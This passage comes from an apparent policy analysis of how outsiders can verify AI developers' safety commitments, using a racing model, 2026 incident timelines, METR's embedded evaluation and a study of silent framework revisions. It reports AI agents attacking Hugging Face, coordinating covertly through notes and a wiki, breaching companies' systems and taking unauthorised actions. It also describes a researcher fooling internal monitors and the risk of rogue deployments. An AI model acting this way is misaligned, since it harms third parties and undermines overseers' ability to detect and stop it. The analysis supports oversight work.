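$$B(L) = \int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds \;+\; e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta)s-\Lambda_s}\,ds,$$

where $\Lambda_s$ is the hazard accumulated over $s$ units of time, or simply $\lambda s$ if the hazard is constant. The first integral covers the period in which the rival's products still improve at the slower speed $g$. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the lasting bonus from the lead. Keeping the commitment is worth $P(0)$, as before. The longest tolerable lag, $L^*$, is the one that makes the two equal: $B(L^*) = P(0)$.

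Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 uses the same two cutoffs as their earlier results. If the hazard is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, joint pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag. If it is between that and $(1-g)\alpha$, joint pacing is an equilibrium exactly when $L \le L^*$. From $(1-g)\alpha$ upwards, it is an equilibrium however long the lag. (Where the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the middle case also requires that it always stay below the upper cutoff.)

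With the numbers used so far ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$, $g = 0.5$) and a constant hazard, the condition can be solved by hand:

$$L^* = -\frac{\ln\left[0.8\,(1-\lambda)(2+\lambda)\right]}{1.5+\lambda}.$$

Pacing is still worth 0.400 at every hazard, but the value of a breach now depends on when the rival sees it:

| Hazard | Breach seen at once | Breach never seen | Longest tolerable lag |
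|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.7, a breach that the rival sees at once starts an ordinary race, which is worth less than pacing. The value of the breach rises with the lag, from 0.387 at a lag of 0.1 to 0.411 at 0.3, and passes 0.400 at a lag of about 0.20. By then the cheating firm can build a lead of about 0.1, which makes its profits roughly 10% higher than in a level race for as long as both firms survive, and this is enough to outweigh the danger.

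A higher hazard makes longer lags tolerable because a firm that cheats benefits from its lead only until a disaster, which is likely to come sooner. At a hazard of 1.0, racing gains a firm nothing even if its rival never finds out, so the length of the lag no longer matters. In the earlier example, this is the hazard above which a firm would slow down whatever its rival did.

The model's unit of time is abstract. If it is ten years, as in the earlier examples, the limit is about two years at a hazard of 0.7 and about six at 0.9. But a firm's own progress then raises its profits by only 20% a year, which seems slow for this industry. If the unit is one year, the limits are ten weeks and 32 weeks, but the discount rate is far too high. The limit of 0.20 units at a hazard of 0.7 is therefore not a deadline for real companies. A more useful result is that the limit shrinks quickly near the lower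 cutoff. With a ten-year unit, it is five months at a hazard of 0.55 and only about one month at 0.51. Firms therefore most need to see each other's work quickly when pacing is only slightly better for them than racing.

Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Proposition 4 uses a weaker equilibrium concept than the earlier results and doesn't require threats to be credible, so Fudenberg and Koh separately check the threat to race after a breach for the middle case. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up one unit of capability every two units of time. At a hazard of 0.7, it avoids at most 1.4 of accumulated hazard in that time, while the logarithm of its profit falls by 2. Racing is therefore its best response to a breach, whatever else the rival may be hiding.

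The formal model assumes that a hidden capability is harmless and useless until the firm deploys it, which isn't true of real AI models used internally. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 to write code and generate data, both of which can help build the next model, so a firm could use a hidden lead to extend it. That would make the tolerable lag shorter than the formula gives. But internal use also carries risks, and a firm that cheats has less to gain if it faces them earlier. The formal model also assumes that every capability becomes known after the same delay. If rivals can find out only through a release, an AI model like Model 2 has no fixed lag.

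### How long the lags have been

Safety incidents give some idea of real lags because they are among the few internal events whose dates outsiders eventually learn. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the core of the attack began on 8 July and that OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the activity leading up to the attack to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. The researchers described this at a security conference on 5 August.

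Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during tests run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Google confirmed this on 18 September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). For Model 2, Anthropic published its report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

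| Event inside the developer | Date | Public disclosure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents begin leaving each other notes | Early May | 5 August | About 13 weeks |
| Core of the attack on Hugging Face begins | 8 July | 21 July | 13 days |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | 18 September | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Anthropic has Model 2 | By 15 July | 14 August | At least 30 days |

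These delays have different causes. OpenAI was slow mainly because it didn't know its agents were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI received an internal alert on 19 July, found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would therefore have made little difference to that part of the timeline.

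Google had much longer to decide whether to publicise its incidents. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, seven or eight weeks before Google confirmed the intrusions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*, Google didn't publicise them until journalists asked. Its reason, as reported in Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, was that its safety measures had worked, because Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real. That is a fair point about the model, but Google still decided by itself which of its incidents outsiders needed to know about.

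How a developer classifies an event can also delay disclosure. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had not disclosed this at the time and had regarded it as another instance of misbehaviour it had already documented. The company said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment (roughly, behaviour developers don't intend) during training and testing. On 16 September it published a framework for doing so, along with six cases it had not previously reported. Fortune (2026) had reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

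Outside testing doesn't guarantee quick disclosure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, and it published this by early August. Irregular, also an outside evaluator, reported to the developers, so the public had to wait for them to disclose what it found. The difference is probably due more to who each evaluator worked for than to how diligent it was.

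The lags could easily be longer for broken commitments than for incidents. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim. When a developer's staff start using a model a week too early, no outsider is a victim, so none has cause to investigate. Periodic reports would help, but slowly. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If the next report comes after six months and again covers events only up to 30 days before publication, outsiders will have to wait until mid-February 2027 to learn of something that happened on 16 July 2026. On the ten-year reading of the model, that seven-month lag is well within the two-year limit at a hazard of 0.7, but exceeds the five-month limit at 0.55.

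### METR's pilot inside four companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing their internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They name METR as an example. This works only if rivals do it too. The delay before a rival finds out is what tempts a firm to cheat, so a firm that admits an evaluator reassures its rivals but learns nothing about them.

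METR tried a version of this for its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, which covered February and March and concerned the risk that AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR could also see the models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before acting, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that negotiated the agreements for METR, says METR also reviewed the companies' control measures and wrote a private report for each company.

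METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also drew on incidents the companies had reported privately. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

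METR came closest to embedding someone in a company when it worked with Anthropic. METR says one of its researchers spent three weeks there attacking a subset of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this much harder, because the monitors would almost immediately have caught a model that wrote down the same plans and brainstorming.

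The access was unusual, but it still left a lot hidden from a verifier of history-dependent commitments. METR relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Whether they had done so in past training affects how far anyone can trust the reasoning to reveal misbehaviour. The inside placement covered one company for three weeks. The assessment period had already ended when OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in early May, about two weeks before METR published.

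The later attack fits METR's conclusion fairly well. Nobody at OpenAI noticed it for days, but once an alert prompted the company to investigate, it found evidence against its own agents within about a day. An active investigation needs a trigger, though, and in this case the victim gave the first public warning.

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw chains of thought, which METR called an excellent precedent. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation to 7 to 13 July, seven days of a sequence that had begun about nine weeks earlier. Outsiders rely on OpenAI's own account for the rest.

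METR argues in its progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing one model when it is publicly deployed. The case for company-wide assessments is at least as strong for checking history-dependent commitments. An assessor of the whole company could ask which models staff were using and since when, whereas a model-by-model assessor would have had no reason to examine Model 2.

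### What the American government sees before a release

The US government also has access to models, but nearly all of it is tied to releases. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give the Commerce Department's testing centre access to models before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

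On 2 June, President Trump added a second channel by signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses that process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

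The 30 days count back from a planned release, so they never start for a model its developer doesn't plan to release, such as Model 2. Developers may ask the government earlier whether a model under development qualifies, but they aren't required to. The designation also depends only on cyber ability, so it wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous mainly because of its abilities in biology or because it sabotaged its developer's safety research.

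Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August and did not publish it. Nolan's sources said that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. That timing makes sense for testing what customers will get, but it is poor for checking a developer's history because most of that history is over by then.

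During the review, the submitted model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees would have limited access to it. Nolan takes this to mean that a company couldn't freely use its own frontier model while the government examined it. If so, the framework includes a short, logged restriction on internal use, which is much closer to a verifiable waiting period than anything else in the American system. But the restriction would come at the end of development, when staff might already have used the model for months.

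Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Outsiders who don't know the threshold can't tell which models should have been reviewed, let alone whether they were. The government is in a stronger position, and the word "voluntary" somewhat understates its influence. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned.

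On 29 September the president and several company leaders signed an accord that comes closer to continuous oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Each company is to set up robust internal controls and hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee is to evaluate the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended system access.

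Unlike testers of finished models, auditors of controls have a reason to look at what happened between releases. The natural way to audit a control that blocks internal use until tests are complete is to take the past year's models and compare the dates when testing finished and internal use began. So the accord could be quite useful for history-dependent commitments. Its usefulness depends largely on who gets the results, though. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and a rival can't base a trigger strategy on reports it doesn't see.

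Trump described the accord as "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole effort. That committee might eventually carry findings from one company to another, but Amodei said at the signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. The accord's text leaves open turning its steps into law later.

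### Independence, secrecy and gaps in access

An evaluator who depends on a company's permission has reason to stay on good terms with it. METR says that companies it has assessed have also provided access and tokens (the units in which they meter model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering. Losing that support would hurt METR because its work is largely studying those companies' models.

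METR's record is some evidence that it is independent of the companies it reviews. It published its finding that its researcher could fool Anthropic's monitors. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that, based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original February report, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that this risk was very low. It also cited evidence that had appeared since, and had no complaint about how Anthropic presented what was available. But the companies it reviewed chose to let it in, and a developer that expected a damaging verdict could decline. The advocacy group secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, argues that Congress should make outside evaluation compulsory, which would deal with refusals but not with who picks and pays the evaluator.

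Government evaluators don't need a company's goodwill in the same way, but they answer to politicians. In 2026 the head of the Commerce Department's centre lost the job after four days, when White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March because the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A company in that position might reasonably worry about what else the government would do with inside knowledge of its work. Having more than one evaluator, each funded by a different source, would help with both kinds of pressure.

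Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle, because developers won't let in someone who might pass their methods to competitors. In METR's pilot, each company could approve which of its non-public evidence became public, though none had editorial control over the report. This approval right protects trade secrets, but it also lets a company withhold evidence that outsiders would need to check a verdict.

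Fudenberg and Koh's game-theoretic model suggests that rivals could manage with much less than the full evidence, because a firm in the model needs to know how far its rival has got but not how. For many commitments, an evaluator could publish only a date and a yes or no, such as the day training ended and whether internal use began at least 14 days later. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but the developer would reveal almost nothing. The developer and evaluator would have to agree on the questions and publication dates in advance. Otherwise the developer could block an unwelcome answer, and nobody could tell whether the evaluator's silence meant a breach or nothing to report.

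Intermittent access is harder to defend. A three-week visit every six months covers about 12% of the time. A developer that knows the dates can wait until the evaluator leaves, and even an honest one may have its worst month between visits. Evaluators can, however, read records of what happened while they were away. If those records are complete, the lag is no longer than the interval between visits plus the time it takes to report. Quarterly visits would then meet the five-month limit in the example above, but visits every six months would not. A permanent placement would shorten the lag further, because an evaluator who sits with the staff hears about a model when people start using it.

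Reading back through records only helps if the developer hasn't chosen which ones to keep or show. This objection applies to every form of access described so far. METR took the companies' word on parts of their training, and OpenAI picked the week that outsiders examined. Access to internal systems partly addresses this problem because evaluators can choose their own samples and compare sources, such as a training log and the bill for computing power. Tamper-evident records would make it harder to change entries afterwards, but neither measure protects against entries that were never made.

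Developers can also be wrong about their own history without hiding anything. As far as OpenAI's managers knew on 17 July, the company was only a worried customer of Hugging Face. An evaluator who relied on what they knew would have believed the same, but one who could read the agents' transcripts might have found the attack while it was still going on.

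## How the commitment's text changes between releases

An auditor must judge each act by the text in force at the time, so even a complete record of a developer's conduct is not enough without the dated versions of its framework. An auditor who checks last year's conduct against the current framework will apply any loosened terms as if they had always been in force.

Anthropic's testing schedule is a small example. Its 2023 policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic (2026) discloses on its policy page that it finished one round three days late. The next version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months, and the February 2026 version replaced that schedule with the periodic Risk Reports. That delay hardly matters, but an auditor who started from the October 2024 text would also have passed a delay of nearly three months.

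A version number doesn't always identify the text. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the number. Zhu found that the first file covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceed them. Zhu's collection therefore includes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A verifier who saves a framework and its hash on the day a developer acts can later show which text applied.

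### How much of a revision readers can see

Few people compare two long policies line by line, so most readers rely on the developer's account of what changed. Zhu measured how complete those accounts are. A silent revision is a material change to a published commitment that the developer's account does not identify.

Seven of the twelve developers in the collection had published at least two labelled versions, which gives 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every insertion and deletion, with five of its revisions. Developers published an itemised changelog for six other pairs and a prose announcement for four. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

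Zhu compared twelve of these pairs one commitment at a time. A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, with a verb anywhere from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the later version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment now appears only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no predecessor as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

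A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength isn't material. A single word can decide whether a change is material. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "for example" isn't material, but dropping one from a list that begins with "including" is, because that list defines what the promise covers.

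For every material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, but in 2026 it changed the interval to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu calls such a change partially announced, because a reader learns that the schedule changed but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

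Suppose a revision contains $M$ material changes, and the developer's account partially announces $P$ of them and leaves out $S$ altogether. The silent revision rate then has two forms:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{S+P}{M}, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M}.$$

Eight of the traced pairs came with an account of the changes. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (95% interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, is 30%. In the table, "weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

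| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
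| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

These rates leave out xAI because it publishes no account that could be checked for completeness. xAI made 88 material changes in its four revisions. Counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Across all twelve pairs, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75%). This percentage can't show whether frameworks are getting weaker overall, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, those 230 would make up 48% of all material changes.

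Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two sociological explanations. Diane Vaughan's work on the *Challenger* disaster describes structural secrecy, in which nobody sees the whole organisation because specialists each see only their own part. That would explain patchy changelogs, but not why they omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. Other sociologists describe organisations whose public rules increasingly differ from what they do. Such an organisation would tend to advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits better, but does not infer intent.

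The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears: developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unannounced. The difference comes from partial announcements, which named the topic but not the change, for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Developers therefore seem about as willing to mention the topic of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but more likely to omit the direction of the change when it is a weakening. The statistical test behind the strict comparison (p = 0.022) also treats each change as independent, although Zhu warns elsewhere that changes within one revision cluster together. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings and three others contained only four each.

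### How far to trust the count

The study's most serious weakness is that the author was the only human who coded the data. A Claude model helped with the first pass, the same model repeated it three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Anthropic makes all of these models, and 165 of the 392 changes came from its revisions. The author also wrote the codebook, settled the coding disputes and held the hypothesis being tested.

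Coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. On that question, the two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all their disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

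When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. This suggests that the strict rate is more reliable. Both rates were lower, at 49% and 20%, when Zhu grouped changes by section of the document and counted a section as announced if the account identified any change in it. It is fair to conclude that developers' accounts miss or blur a large share of material changes, but the "two thirds" figure depends on counting commitment by commitment. Zhu also did not compare AI developers with other industries, so nobody knows whether they are unusual.

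### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic gave up its original promise to pause in two steps and drew attention only to the second. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the pause with a looser duty. If Anthropic couldn't immediately put in place the safeguards a model needed, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, and two of its officers could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, where Anthropic described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That description is defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it that Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with one to act promptly.

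Version 2.2 still included a narrower commitment to pause. Anthropic would monitor each model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and compare it with the model that had required a stricter security standard called ASL-3. If the new model was at least as capable, the company would pause training until it had implemented the standard and established that it was sufficient. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so this clause was probably not delaying any training by 2026. The clause mattered less than the broader promise behind it, to reduce the risk from Anthropic's models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did.

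Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, withdrew that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. In place of the pause, the company publishes a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also publishes Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. Promises to delay remain only in an appendix and depend on what competitors do.

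Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while less careful ones continue, it argues, the others set the pace of development and the company that paused can no longer do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the political climate had moved away from regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest security standard for model weights as currently not possible. Anthropic could have defined the future standards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the standards.

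The argument is right that a commitment a company can't carry out isn't credible, and that removing it openly is better than breaking it later. But Fudenberg and Koh's model supports only part of the claim about a lone pause. In that model, a firm that slows alone bears the whole cost, but the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead. A pause by the leader makes everyone safer until a rival catches up, while a pause by a trailing firm doesn't reduce the hazard. The case for dropping an unconditional pause is therefore much better for a follower than for a leader.

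*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's direction. One was that version 3.0 abandons any unilateral commitment to slow or stop when the company can't give adequate assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of decisions Anthropic had made to its own disadvantage, including supporting California's Senate Bill 53 and delaying Mythos. Those decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't let an outsider predict when it will next do so, which was the purpose of the written commitment.

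A verifier also needs both the test record and the dated text to judge whether a rule changed before or after it came due. Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. A verifier should welcome that, since a company that changes a rule before it applies hasn't escaped a breach. But the same announcement conceded that some models had clearly approached a threshold and that the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. None of this is evidence of bad faith.

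Zhu counts the removal of the pause as announced, because Anthropic explained at length that it was loosening unilateral commitments. Anthropic gave no such explanation for many smaller changes made at the same time. Of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also stopped requiring a full assessment whenever a model had used four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) as the last model assessed. Anthropic announced the new schedule for reports but not the removal of this trigger, which outsiders could have used to work out when an assessment was due.

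### Restraint that depends on rivals

The appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) describes two situations in which the company must delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic must match their overall level of risk reduction or delay until it can.

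Neither duty applies if one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. This follows from the company's reasoning about lone pauses, but it means the duties don't cover what may be both the most likely situation and the most dangerous one. The duties also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell whether it has a lead or whether its competitors are safe, because both require clear or strong evidence. A rival that keeps a powerful model secret for six months makes a required delay less likely, because Anthropic will find it harder to know whether it has a lead. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too and would strongly consider it, but doesn't oblige it to do so.

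A verifier would also have to know which definition of "highly capable" applied. Anthropic revised the underlying threshold in April and again on 8 July. Roughly, a model or a series of models crosses it by doubling the pace of AI progress. The July revision made clear that a constant or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Because that figure is so close to a doubling, a small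 change in the definition could decide whether a duty exists.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner notes that the system card for Anthropic's newest released model, dated the day before, said that model had not met the threshold, and that the filing doesn't identify the future models or say when they will arrive. If they are imminent, half of the condition for the leader's duty to delay already holds. The other half depends on how Anthropic views its competitors, which is unclear from the filing.

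OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction. Under section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards for models that reach a "High" or "Critical" level of capability if another developer releases a system at one of those levels without comparable safeguards. The clause appears in the April 2025 version, the latest in Zhu's collection, and OpenAI announced the addition in its changelog. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision similarly let the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

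Missing information about rivals therefore favours caution at OpenAI, which keeps its safeguards unless it finds a reason to relax them, but favours continuing at Anthropic, which has no duty to delay unless it finds evidence that creates one. OpenAI's trigger is also easier to check, at least in part, because a rival's release is public and outsiders can test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. They can't easily see how well the rival monitors its users or protects its weights, which "comparable safeguards" presumably includes.

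The developer that benefits from a relaxed rule is also the main judge of whether its rivals' conduct justifies relaxing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in the decision, the Risk Report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. When Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and relies on that comparison, it must describe in the report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how this affected its decision, though it may redact the public version. Anthropic also commissions an outside compliance review about once a year, but the review covers procedure, not whether the company's decisions were right.

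One company's mistake about a rival could loosen another company's commitments. If OpenAI wrongly concluded that a competitor had weak safeguards and relaxed its own, Anthropic would lose its strong evidence that all its competitors were safe, and a duty to delay that depended on that evidence would lapse. An evaluator with access to several companies could reduce this risk by answering a few agreed questions about each of them. METR's proposed escape clause would also help, because a developer would have to declare that it was using the clause. A dated declaration would give a verifier a starting point even if the evidence behind it stayed secret.

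### What the law requires when a framework changes

Zhu summarises the two legal regimes that now cover revisions. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within thirty days, but only if the change is a "material modification", which the law doesn't define. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, to include with each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and to give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

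If a developer changes a rule on 1 March and publishes the new text thirty days later, an outsider will check an act on 5 March against the wrong version for almost four weeks. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since it commits the company to publishing each new version on or before the date it takes effect and recording the differences in a changelog. Version 3.0 made 86 material changes, but its changelog entry is two sentences long. One describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite, and the other links to the announcement.

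California's Senate Bill 53 may not apply to the document that most people read, because Anthropic handles its duties under the law in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin criticises this framework as weaker and as having no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic issued it in December 2025 and revised it in March, June and July 2026. Zhu could find only the July version, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier ones from the hosting site. The July version's changelog lists changes such as the March revision of the risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk, but nobody can check whether those tiers became stricter or looser without the earlier texts. Unless someone kept a copy, outsiders can't obtain the text that applied in the law's first 29 weeks.

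Anthropic keeps better public records of its non-binding goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the old wording of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. For the goal of finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, it lists the dates when the company set the goal (19 February 2026), met it (6 October) and removed it from the roadmap (19 October). Keeping the same records for the withdrawn frameworks would solve the problem with them and take almost no effort.

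Zhu found no sign that the California law had made revisions more transparent. The strict silent rate was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law had no effect, and some of the later ones came from different companies. But the law requires companies to explain why a framework changed, which they can do without identifying what they changed.

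### Would a list of every change help?

Microsoft's change from six months to twelve shows how the possible forms of disclosure differ. The justification and changelog entries below both come from one line in Microsoft's changelog. The other entries show what a redline and a full list would have contained.

| Form | What the reader would see | What the reader must still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The schedule now matches legal obligations | What the schedule was and what it is now |
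| General changelog | The company adjusted the update cadence | Whether reviews became more or less frequent |
| Redline | "Six" struck out and "twelve" inserted | Whether the change matters and which way it goes |
| List of changes | Review interval weakened from six months to twelve | Whether the list is complete |

Zhu proposes that the law require the last of these, an "enumeration duty" to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Meta has already written such an entry. One line in its 2026 changelog discloses a substantial weakening, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", in the measure for models at its high risk threshold.

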